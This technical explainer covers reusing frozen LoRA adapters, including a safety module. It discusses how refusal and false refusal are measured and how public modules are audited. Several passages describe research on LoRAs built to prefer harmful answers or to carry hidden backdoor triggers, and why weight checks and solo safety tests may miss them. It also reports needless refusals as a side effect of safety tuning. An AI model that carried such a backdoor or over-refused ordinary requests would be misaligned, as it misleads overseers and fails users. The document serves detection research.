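# Reusing and recombining frozen adapter modules: safety, attribution and the limits of reuse

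## What adapter modules are and what it means to reuse them frozen

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a large neural network to change its behaviour without changing the network's own weights. Developers of language models mostly use adapters to specialise a general model with little compute, and many publish the adapters they train. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) report in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that the model repository Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, the most common type of adapter. Because each adapter is a separate file, a developer can also reuse an existing one frozen, adding it to a model alongside others without changing its weights.

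Suppose a company builds its products on one language model whose weights anyone can download. It has three task models, each a version of that model fine-tuned for one job: answering customers' questions, summarising contracts or writing database queries. A different team has trained a safety module, an adapter that makes the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company wants to attach this module to all three task models, and to a fourth that arrives next month, without retraining it. At most, it wants to fit a few numbers that set how strongly the module acts in each model. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this, reusing one frozen safety adapter across four task models.

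### Weight matrices, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a few weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and multiplying the vector by a matrix gives a new vector. Between multiplications the layer applies nonlinear functions, so a change in an early layer can have disproportionate effects in later ones.

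Training sets the numbers in the matrices. The company starts with the base model, which its makers have already trained on a great deal of text and usually also to follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one job. Full fine-tuning adjusts every matrix and produces a second model as large as the original.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix it changes. They left the original matrix alone and trained two thin matrices whose product they added to it:

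W′ = W + sBA

Here W is the base model's weight matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns, and W′ is the matrix the adapted model uses. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, is small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. The scaling factor s is fixed. They set it to a constant divided by r, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes. For an input vector x, the adapted matrix gives Wx + sBAx. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

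The term sBA is the adapter's update, written ΔW. A module is an adapter that its developers have trained and then frozen for reuse, and whoever reuses it can multiply its update by a coefficient c. With a task module and the safety module attached, each matrix becomes

W′ = W + c_task ΔW_task + c_safe ΔW_safe

and the result is a combined model. If the company made a task model by full fine-tuning instead, the safety update goes on top of the changed matrix, provided the shapes match. Liu and colleagues set out the usual choices for how finely to divide the coefficients: one per module for the whole model, one per layer, one for each half of a layer, or one per matrix.

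A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank r, LoRA trains r(d_in + d_out) numbers per matrix, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. At rank 16 this comes to 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or less than 1% of the full matrix. When the module is frozen, only one coefficient is left to train. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each.

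| What the developer trains | One matrix | 128 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight (full fine-tuning) | 16,777,216 | 2,147,483,648 |
| A new LoRA at rank 16 | 131,072 | 16,777,216 |
| One coefficient per matrix on a frozen module | 1 | 128 |

### What freezing guarantees

Cutting the trained numbers from 16 million to 128 saves little computation beyond what LoRA already saves. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the model's own weights. Those frozen weights still have to be held in memory, so training fewer numbers frees very little more. Fitting the coefficients also still requires running every example through the whole model.

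The case for needing less data is stronger, though this benefit is not guaranteed either. A set of 128 coefficients can memorise far less of its training data than 16 million weights can, so a few dozen examples might be enough to set the coefficients. But Liu and colleagues point out that a few dozen examples are often enough to train an ordinary LoRA too. Coefficients can also only strengthen, weaken or reverse existing updates, so needing less data helps only if the module already does roughly what the new model needs, which has to be tested by experiment.

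Removing a module is more reliable. To switch tasks, Hu and colleagues subtract BA from the weights, which restores the base model exactly apart from rounding error, and then add another adapter's product. Adapters also save storage. By their count, 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes with adapters and 35 terabytes as full copies. But subtraction restores only the weights that the module changed. If the company trained its contract module with the safety module attached, the contract module was fitted to a model that no longer exists once the safety module is removed. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper on image generators, proposes the reverse order, detaching a safety LoRA during fine-tuning and re-attaching it when the model generates images, on the grounds that a model fine-tuned with the safety LoRA in place is more likely to relearn the content the LoRA was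 meant to suppress.

A company that freezes its modules can also keep an exact record of which file went into which model and at what strength. If a module turns out to be defective, the company can use this record to find every product that contains it. The record does not establish that a module caused a given behaviour. Attributing the behaviour to the module requires an intervention, such as removing the module and measuring again.

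Freezing the safety module does not let the company test it once, thoroughly, and rely on the result wherever the module is used, although such separate testing is perhaps the most attractive reason to freeze it. The module's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. The module adds sBAx to a layer's output. The company has fixed s, B and A, but x comes from all the earlier layers, which the task module has changed.

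In a made-up example, the safety module has rank 1, so A is a single row and Ax is a single number that measures how far x points in one direction. B turns that number into a push towards refusing. Suppose that in the base model Ax is 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The company attaches its contract module, which alters the earlier layers so that Ax falls to 0.5 on harmful prompts. The push towards refusal is now a quarter of what it was, although the safety module is unchanged. A coefficient of 4 would restore the original push. But if the contract module also raises Ax to 0.5 on harmless prompts, any coefficient pushes both kinds of prompt equally hard. Raising it would then cause more needless refusals, and lowering it would cause more missed ones.

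Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, measured this kind of shift in image classifiers. They merged models fine-tuned on eight separate tasks into a single set of weights, then compared the inputs reaching each layer before and after the merge. The inputs had shifted at every layer, and the shift grew sharply with depth and was larger in the bigger network. Merging eight models probably disrupts them more than adding one safety module to one task model would, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the company's case. The mechanism should, because a language model's layers also feed one another. Many merging methods leave this mechanism out of their calculations. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) acknowledges that treating each layer independently gives a formula that is easy to solve but ignores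 interactions across layers. Any difference between a combined model's behaviour and the sum of its modules' separate effects is the interaction between the modules, and testing them one at a time cannot reveal it.

### How researchers measure refusal

To find out whether the safety module still works on the contract model, the company would usually measure the model's attack success rate (ASR). A tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a judge assesses each answer. The ASR is the share of prompts to which the judge finds that the model gave a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer.

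A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the ASR should be reported with the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The XSTest test set measures this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, a model might refuse to answer a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) treats false refusal as a side effect of safety fine-tuning and gives an example in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refuses a harmless XSTest request. A safety module could easily have the same side effect, and its ASR alone would not show it.

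The judge is usually another model, and judges differ in what they measure. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave GPT-4 a usage policy, the harmful instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it score the answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" counts only answers that score 5, which makes it a strict version of the ASR. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compared two other judges on the same answers. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels an answer safe or unsafe. The evaluator that comes with the test set SORRY-Bench decides whether the model complied or refused. If someone asks about a dangerous drug and the model gives a general warning about its risks, the answer may count as compliance and still be safe. Compliance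 rates were generally higher than the harmfulness rates from Llama Guard 3, and for the smallest model the two often moved in opposite directions during training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a simpler error in measuring harm. Some of their models, fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, began to answer harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of those answers unsafe, although a single letter is useless to an attacker. The measured harm went up because the models had lost the ability to write sentences. The researchers recommend checking the coherence of the answers alongside any safety score, which seems like the minimum for a company whose task models produce short or rigidly formatted output.

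### Why task models need safety added back

The company's base model refuses harmful requests, but the task models built on it may not. Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data with no harmful intent, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Dolly, a similar collection, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for the Llama model and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased harmfulness further. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it, but did not determine which.

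The obvious remedy is to mix safety examples into the task data. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, adding between 250 and 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. Each new task model would also need the same treatment, and a reusable safety module is an attempt to do this work only once.

Both of those models are old, and the later evidence is more mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems still made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and saw harmfulness generally rise over the first two passes through the data and then fall. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmfulness, had improved.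 Whether a model seemed safer or less safe could depend on the test set. After training on the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had already found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. So harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, sometimes badly, but the company should measure its own three models before assuming they all need repair.

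Suppose it does, and finds a loss in each. Does reusing the frozen module lower the ASR on every task model without increasing false refusals or harming task performance? Does it work better than training a new LoRA on the same examples? If the contract model later starts refusing to summarise ordinary clauses, can anyone trace that behaviour to a particular module? And when does the safety module fail on a given model whatever coefficients are chosen?

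## Checking a module before it is combined

The company did not train its safety module, and it may well get others from a public repository. Before combining any of them, it should check which base model each was trained on, how large the update is, what the module does when attached alone, and whether the model is still safe with it attached. The first two checks are quick and do not require running the model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) required modules to pass both checks before including them in an experiment on combining public LoRAs, and rejected two of their six candidates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

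### The base model

An update is a correction to one particular set of weights, so the company checks that the module's base model is exactly the one it intends to use. A LoRA's configuration file normally names the base model. A mismatched module will often load without an error, because successive versions of a model can have matrices of the same shape. One of the two rejected modules was listed on Hugging Face as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file and repository title both named Llama 3.

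Aharon and colleagues estimated how common such problems are by searching Hugging Face for LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and drawing 40 at random from each set of results. Only 6 of the 80 (7.5%) passed both checks, and all six were for Llama. Eighteen failed to load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were listed with a different base model and 11 had updates close to zero. Samples for three other models had pass rates between 7.5% and 12.5%.

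The 7.5% describes how a developer would fare by taking search results at face value, not the share of public LoRAs that work. A LoRA for Mistral v0.2 may work well for v0.2 users, and it counts as a failure here only because a search for Mistral LoRAs returned it. Researchers can make the same mistake. According to Aharon and colleagues, Liu and colleagues recycled about a thousand public LoRAs after filtering out only those with mismatched shapes or invalid numbers, which would not catch a LoRA made for the wrong version.

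Aharon and colleagues then added modules to the base model, with every coefficient set to 1, and measured the damage on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Modules added | GSM8K accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | |
| Four that passed the checks | 0.615 | −9.2 |
| Those four and the near-zero module | 0.612 | −9.6 |
| Those four and the wrong-base module | 0.381 | −32.7 |
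| Those four and both rejected modules | 0.367 | −34.0 |
| Two of the four and both rejected modules | 0.491 | −21.7 |

The last row reproduces the set Aharon and colleagues had before the audit, so their main comparison is between a loss of 21.7 points and a loss of 9.2. The smaller loss is listed as 10.5 points in their main results table, which uses an earlier run in which the same four modules scored 0.603. The modules scored 0.615 in the later run. They attribute the difference to updates in the evaluation software, and it is within the standard error of 1.3 points.

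They attribute nearly all the extra damage to the module being made for a different base model. The experiment shows that this module did the damage, but not that the mismatch was the reason. They do not report how the module behaves on Llama 3, the model it was made for, and its update is nearly three times as large as the largest of the other four, so it might have ruined Llama 3's arithmetic too.

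There is also evidence that updates can still work after being moved between these two versions. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) added the whole change that instruction tuning had made to Llama 3.0 8B to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, compared with 86.5% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. These updates came from full fine-tuning, not LoRA, and the result depended on how far apart the versions were. In a test on saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, the latest checkpoint's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 77.1% with an update from the second-latest checkpoint, but fell to 19.6% with one from the earliest.

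The result for LoRAs is less encouraging. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained a LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B and attached it to four copies of the model that they had pretrained further on material such as biomedical papers and news. The LoRA did worse on every copy than on the original model, but still better than no module. So a mismatch between a module and its base model is a reason to find another module or to test this one properly on the new base, but it doesn't prove that the module will fail.

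If the company built its contract model by full fine-tuning, an exact match is also impossible, because no existing module will have that model as its recorded base. The company can require that the contract model and the safety module both descend from the same version, but beyond that it has to rely on tests.

### The size of the update

Aharon and colleagues measure the size of a module's update as

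N = √( Σ ‖sBA‖²_F )

The sum runs over every weight matrix the module changes. The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. A module passes if N is greater than 1.0.

The formula has to use the product BA because, as Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) explain in *W2T*, infinitely many pairs of B and A give the same update. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the update unchanged, so the size of either matrix alone means little. The company can calculate the norm without building the full product, because a standard decomposition of the two thin matrices reduces a rank-16 update to a 16 by 16 matrix with the same norm.

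The second module that Aharon and colleagues rejected, supposedly a specialist in code, had a norm of 0.02. On ten short prompts, the model's most likely next token was the same with and without it. Adding such a module is harmless, but a developer who thinks the model has four working modules really has three. The wrong-base module shifted the model's predictions on the same prompts about as much as the legitimate modules did, so only the name in the configuration file revealed the problem.

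The threshold of 1.0 is fairly arbitrary. Aharon and colleagues write that any value from 0.1 to 1.5 would give the same decisions, but one of the modules they accepted has a norm of 1.07 and would fail at 1.5. The norm also tends to grow with the number of matrices a module changes. A company working with a different model would do better to look for modules whose norms are far below the rest, instead of copying this threshold.

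### What the module does alone

The four accepted modules came with the labels mathematics, code, general language and medicine. Aharon and colleagues attached each one to the base model on its own. In the table below, MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Module | Norm | Change on a test of its own subject | Change on GSM8K |
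|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.6 | +1.0 (MATH-500) | −4.7 |
| Code | 1.7 | −3.0 (HumanEval) | −2.2 |
| General language | 1.1 | +2.6 (TruthfulQA) | −5.3 |
| Medicine | 1.6 | not tested | +1.6 |

All four modules had passed both earlier checks, but none clearly improved the model at anything. The mathematics module's one-point gain on MATH-500 is smaller than the standard error of 1.6, and the module made the model worse at school mathematics. The general-language module's gain is borderline.

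A second experiment, on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, produced a worse case. A module with the correct base and a norm of 7.5 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 0.498 to 0.365 when used alone. Its repository's name suggests that it was built for function calling (getting a model to issue commands to other software), so there was perhaps little reason to expect it to help with math. But a company that tested only the combined model might have blamed the method of combination for a low score.

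The solo scores also affect how to interpret the paper's results for combining the four Llama modules. TIES, one of the methods the paper compares, drops the smallest changes in each update. Where updates would move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in one direction.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no modules | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Plain sum | 0.603 | 0.445 |
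| Sum scaled by 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 |

Halving the sum brings GSM8K back to the base model's level and recovers most of the loss on HumanEval, probably because the total change is smaller. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which unscaled updates from dissimilar models accumulate until they disrupt the model. But a coefficient of 0 would have restored both scores exactly. No module clearly helped with GSM8K on its own, so the score of 0.705 shows that the halved updates did little harm there, but it isn't evidence that they contributed anything. Aharon and colleagues partly concede this. On Mistral, with the two modules that passed, the plain sum scored 0.447, the halved sum 0.492 and TIES 0.465, against 0.498 for the base model.

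Another experiment searched for the best coefficient for each module among −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, scoring the options on 200 GSM8K training problems. The search left three modules at 1 and gave the mathematics module −0.5, which subtracts half of its update from the model. Accuracy on the 200 problems rose from 0.405 to 0.490. On the full test, this combination scored 0.672, better than the plain sum but 3.3 points worse than halving every module's update. On HumanEval it scored 0.555, about the same as halving.

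The search record appears inconsistent. By the paper's description of the procedure, the final set of coefficients should appear in the record three times, but its scores there differ (0.490, 0.470 and 0.340). The −0.5 coefficient is best treated as a hint that the mathematics module hurts GSM8K, which its solo test had already shown, and not as a setting to copy.

### Equal coefficients and unequal influence

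In the plain sum, all four modules had a coefficient of 1, but the mathematics module had a norm of 16.6 and the others had norms of 1.7, 1.1 and 1.6. The mathematics module therefore accounts for about 98% of the sum of the squared norms. If the four updates point in unrelated directions, their sum is mostly the mathematics update. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that injecting a single high-norm update degraded every merging method it tested, with losses of up to 14%. A simple remedy is to rescale every update to the smallest norm before averaging, which *Task Alignment* (2026) uses as a baseline for vision models. Here that would multiply the mathematics update by about 0.06.

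Rescaling updates to the same size does not make them equally influential. The general-language module is one fifteenth the size of the mathematics module, yet it lowered GSM8K accuracy slightly more when each was tested alone. In the experiment with the rejected modules, the combinations in the last two rows differ only in whether they include the accepted code and medicine modules. Both are small, and alone they changed GSM8K accuracy by −2.2 and +1.6 points. Adding them to a model that already contained the other four lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, from 0.491 to 0.367. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is far outside the standard error. It looks like a large interaction that neither the norms nor the solo scores would have predicted.

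### Whether the module is safe alone

Aharon and colleagues did not test whether their modules made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. This would have been worth testing because *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that both of the base models they used lose some safety after harmless LoRA fine-tuning. The test is to attach the module alone, measure the attack success rate and the false refusal rate, and compare both rates with the base model's on the same prompts.

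A good score on a module's own task does not replace a safety check. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the most accurate LoRA they had trained for each model and dataset. On yes-or-no reading questions, the best LoRA for Llama-3.2-1B raised accuracy from 42.1% to 87.3%, but harmful answers also rose, from 9.4% to 17.1%. On science questions, the best LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy from 48.1% to 74.1%, and harmful answers fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. For modules that answer in a fixed format, the researchers suggest rewriting the harmful prompts to match it, for example as multiple-choice questions.

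The test should also be repeated. Fraser and colleagues ran the same 440 harmful prompts five times through a single fine-tuned model, with some randomness in its word choice, and found enough variation that a lucky run could change a researcher's conclusion. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. If a module's developers retrain it, even with identical data and settings, the company should test the result as a new module.

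Testing the safety module alone is less informative because the base model already refuses nearly every harmful prompt, so the attack success rate (ASR) can fall only slightly. The test can still detect more false refusals or a loss of ability, and either would be a reason to rework the module.

### What the weights reveal about the training objective

A safety test finds only the kinds of harm its prompts cover. It would be useful to learn directly from the weights what the developer trained the module to do. Paul (2026) tried this with 38 LoRAs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, and fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance.

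Paul made ten of the modules, the healthy ones, by ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Another fourteen came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers to a prompt. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight modules learned to favour the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. He made ten more without training, by computing a direction in the model's internal activity linked to refusal or to flattery and writing it directly into the LoRA matrices. The last four were left over from a pilot.

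For each changed matrix, Paul computed the size of the update, how evenly it was spread over its main directions, and how closely those directions matched the average healthy module. Paul then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the groups using these measures. Its AUC was 1.00 for healthy against altered modules and for every pair of groups. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and guessing gives 0.5. Most of the information came from direction. Size correlated with how long Paul had trained a module but could not distinguish the harmful objective from the unhelpful one, so the norm check would not separate them either.

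Paul also ran 330 harmful prompts through the models. The attack success rate averaged 26.6% for the modules trained to prefer harmful answers, 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful ones and 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 modules, the classifier's score and the attack success rate had a rank correlation of 0.72. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the healthy group and the rest, so it is weak evidence that the score tracks how harmful an altered module is.

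The results do not yet justify relying on this classifier. The test of healthy against altered modules used only 11 modules and the comparison of the two DPO groups used five, all for one small model. The healthy modules were also trained by a different method from the DPO modules, so the classifier could have separated them by detecting the method rather than harm. Comparing the two DPO groups avoids that problem, but five is a very small sample. When Paul trained the classifier on healthy and DPO modules and applied it to the modules made without training, the AUC was 0.00, meaning that it rated them all healthier than every DPO module. The modules made without training had broken the model so badly that it only repeated itself, so they are a poor test of a working attack by another method. Even so, a company that does not know how a stranger trained a module cannot assume that the classifier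 applies to it.

Other attempts to read the weights have also succeeded mainly on familiar modules. Han and colleagues predicted LoRAs' scores on a science test with an average error of 0.32 points, but only within a collection made for that test. When they tried to identify the emotions in another set of LoRAs' training text, their AUC was only 0.61. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They trained a separate classifier for each of three small models, and each classifier made no errors on 50 clean and 50 backdoored modules. But the test modules used the same two kinds of trigger as the training modules, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector. Even for modules like these, zero false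 alarms on 50 clean modules is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%.

A module can therefore name the right base model, have an ordinary norm and still be useless, as the mathematics module nearly was. The first two checks would also pass one of Paul's modules that had learned to prefer harmful answers, provided its update was large enough. The solo safety test would probably catch that module, because its ASR is more than twice that of the healthy ones. The test would probably miss a backdoor, since its prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

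## Adding modules together and fitting the coefficients

Suppose the company's contract module and safety module have both passed these checks. The company now has to add them to one model and decide how strong each should be. Two LoRAs can be added in two ways, which produce different models.

### Two ways to add LoRAs

Leaving out the fixed scaling factor, a developer who multiplies each module's two thin matrices first and adds the products afterwards gets

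c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

This is the product sum, and Liu and colleagues use it too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, added the thin matrices first and multiplied the results. Expanding their formula gives

(c₁B₁ + c₂B₂)(c₁A₁ + c₂A₂) = c₁²B₁A₁ + c₂²B₂A₂ + c₁c₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are cross terms, which belong to neither module. Take two rank-one modules that act on vectors of two numbers. Module 1 reads and changes only the first number (B₁ is a column of 1 and 0, and A₁ a row of 1 and 0). Module 2 does the same with the second number. With both coefficients at 0.5, the combined updates are:

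| | Product sum | Factor sum |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the factor sum, each number also affects the other, which doesn't happen with either module on its own. If module 1 handles contracts and module 2 handles safety, B₂A₁ takes the inputs that the contract module responds to, such as a contract clause, and applies the safety module's push towards refusal. The model could then refuse a harmless request that neither module alone would make it refuse.

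The cross terms also depend on how each module is stored. Doubling B₁ and halving A₁ leaves module 1's own update unchanged, but in the example it changes the two off-diagonal entries from 0.25 each to 0.5 and 0.125. Replacing a module file with one that behaves identically alone can therefore change the combined model.

The factor sum also squares the coefficients. With one module, the update is c²BA, so coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 both add a quarter of the module. With two modules, reversing the sign of one coefficient reverses the cross terms but still adds that module's own update. Huang and colleagues allow negative coefficients, but these cannot subtract a module in their formula, whereas the −0.5 on the mathematics module did subtract it in the search by Aharon and colleagues.

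The factor sum combines any number of modules of the same rank into one LoRA of that rank. Thirty rank-16 modules become one rank-16 LoRA, while their product sum can have rank 480. The higher rank doesn't matter if the company folds the product sum into the base model's weights. If it wants a separate file, it can store the product sum exactly by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices. It can also compress the product sum with a singular value decomposition, which keeps only the strongest directions of the update, but this can remove a whole module. In the example, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4, compressing to rank one removes module 2 completely. A small safety module next to a large task module could disappear in a similar way, so the company should test again after compressing.

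PEFT, the Hugging Face library that Huang and colleagues used to train their modules, can combine LoRAs with options named "linear", "cat" and "svd", which suggest adding, stacking and compressing. The name "linear" could describe either formula, and the code behind an option can change between versions. The company can check its installed version by running the two-by-two example with the scaling factors set to 1 and, for "svd", a rank of 2. If the result is 0.5 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, the option uses the product sum. If it is 0.25 in every cell, the option uses the LoraHub formula. A result of 0.5 in every cell would mean that the library multiplies each thin matrix by the square root of its coefficient, which undoes the squaring but keeps the cross terms.

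The product sum is better for a company that wants to trace behaviour to modules, because it keeps each module's contribution to a matrix separate. But modules can still affect one another across layers.

### How many coefficients to fit

A LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B can adapt seven matrices in each of 32 layers, or 224 in all. The number of coefficients depends on how finely the developer divides this set of matrices.

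| One coefficient per module for | 2 modules | 30 modules |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2 | 30 |
| Each layer | 64 | 960 |
| Each half of a layer | 128 | 1,920 |
| Each matrix | 448 | 6,720 |

Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that one coefficient per matrix worked best. In their main experiment they combined 30 public modules for each of 62 tasks, with 80 examples per task for fitting and 20 for validation. Their version of LoraHub, with one coefficient per module, averaged 56.3% on the test questions. AdaMerging, with one per matrix, averaged 65.2%, and the base model averaged 46.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that LoraHub's coarse coefficients explain most of the gap between the two methods, but the methods also fit their coefficients differently, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. AdaMerging had 84 coefficients for every training example, which made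 overfitting an obvious risk, but it still scored higher than LoraHub on the unseen test questions.

More direct evidence comes from So, Wu and Lin (2026), in *GRIP*. They blended two complete versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. Each part k of the blended model has weights

θ_k = α_k θ_k(reasoning) + (1 − α_k) θ_k(brief)

This is the same as starting with the brief model and adding the difference between the two models, multiplied by a coefficient α_k. The arithmetic is therefore the same as for adding a single module, though this module is much larger than a LoRA. GRIP fits 74 of these coefficients. Each of the 36 layers has one for its attention half, which moves information between words, and one for its feed-forward half, which processes each word separately. Two more cover the remaining parts.

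Before fitting any coefficients, So and colleagues varied the ratio for one half of every layer while holding the rest of the model at 0.5. Changing the attention halves had little effect, and average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed between 69.0% and 72.2%. Changing the feed-forward halves moved it between 61.2% and 78.2%. The best single ratio for the whole model reached 76.0%. This is a good reason to give the two halves separate coefficients, although they found the 78.2% setting by trying several on the test questions, which inflates its score.

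The case for giving every layer its own ratio is weaker. All 74 fitted ratios together reached 76.5%, less than the 78.2% from two ratios set by hand, though the fitting also rewarded short answers. The fitted ratios all started at 0.8 and spread to a standard deviation of about 0.30 across layers, with early layers staying closest to the reasoning model, but this doesn't show that varying the ratios helped. When So and colleagues used one ratio per layer, 38 in all, accuracy fell to 73.5%. But they measured that version after 230 training steps and the full version after 750, so the shorter training may explain some of the difference.

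### Searching without gradients

LoraHub is the best-known early attempt to fit coefficients to a new task. Huang and colleagues used FLAN-T5-large, a small model by current standards, and trained a collection of LoRAs on tasks from its original instruction training. For each new task they drew 20 of these modules at random and set all their coefficients to zero. They then searched for the coefficients that minimised

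L + 0.05 Σ|cᵢ|

where L is the model's average error on five examples of the task. The second term penalises large coefficients, and the search also kept each one between −1.5 and 1.5. They used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which tries a batch of settings, sees which do best and draws the next batch from nearby. After at most 40 steps they kept the best setting.

They tested the result on the 27 tasks of Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions, and averaged three runs with different examples.

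| Method | Average score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 27.0 | 112 |
| LoraHub | 34.7 | 112 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 37.3 | 598 |
| New LoRA trained on the five examples | 37.7 | 112 |
| Full fine-tuning on the five examples | 42.1 | 112 |

LoraHub improved on the base model but did worse than training a new LoRA on the same five examples. However, its search only runs the model forwards and needed about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 34 for training a LoRA. It could finish in under a minute on one A100 chip. LoraHub scored 2.6 points lower than putting examples in the prompt, but the input for each question was less than a fifth as long, so the total saving in text processed grows with every question the company answers.

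Five of the 27 tasks account for about 90% of LoraHub's average gain over the base model, and LoraHub did worse than the base model on ten. The base model scored zero on two of those five tasks. Both are multiple-choice, so guessing should have scored higher, and the base model was probably giving its answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. Much of LoraHub's gain may therefore come from using the right answer format, which would also explain how modules trained on tasks the base model had already seen could help so much.

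Huang and colleagues also report a score of 41.2, which would put LoraHub ahead of prompting with examples. To get this figure, they used test scores to pick the best of three runs on each task, which nobody can do in advance. With the same selection, the new LoRA scores 40.9 and full fine-tuning scores 46.2.

Combining modules did better than picking one. When Huang and colleagues used only the module with the lowest error on the five examples, the average score was 31.7. In another test, they added a module trained on the target task itself to the candidates, and the search gave it the highest coefficient. The results varied mostly with which 20 modules they had drawn, not with the randomness in the search. But choosing the 20 modules with the lowest error raised the average only slightly, to 35.4.

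### Fitting with gradients

Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in each coefficient would change the error. For the product sum, the rule is

∂L/∂c = Σ (∂L/∂W′) × ΔW

The sum runs over every entry of the matrix. The developer computes the same gradient as in full fine-tuning, then keeps only the part that points along the module's update. This requires a backward pass through the whole model, so gradient fitting needs far more memory than LoraHub's search, however few coefficients there are.

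The factor sum also prevents gradient descent from starting with all coefficients at zero, because every term contains a product of two coefficients and the gradient at that point is zero. LoraHub can start from zero only because it does not use gradients. With the product sum, Liu and colleagues could start at zero and use gradient descent, which worked better than a gradient-free search in their preliminary experiments.

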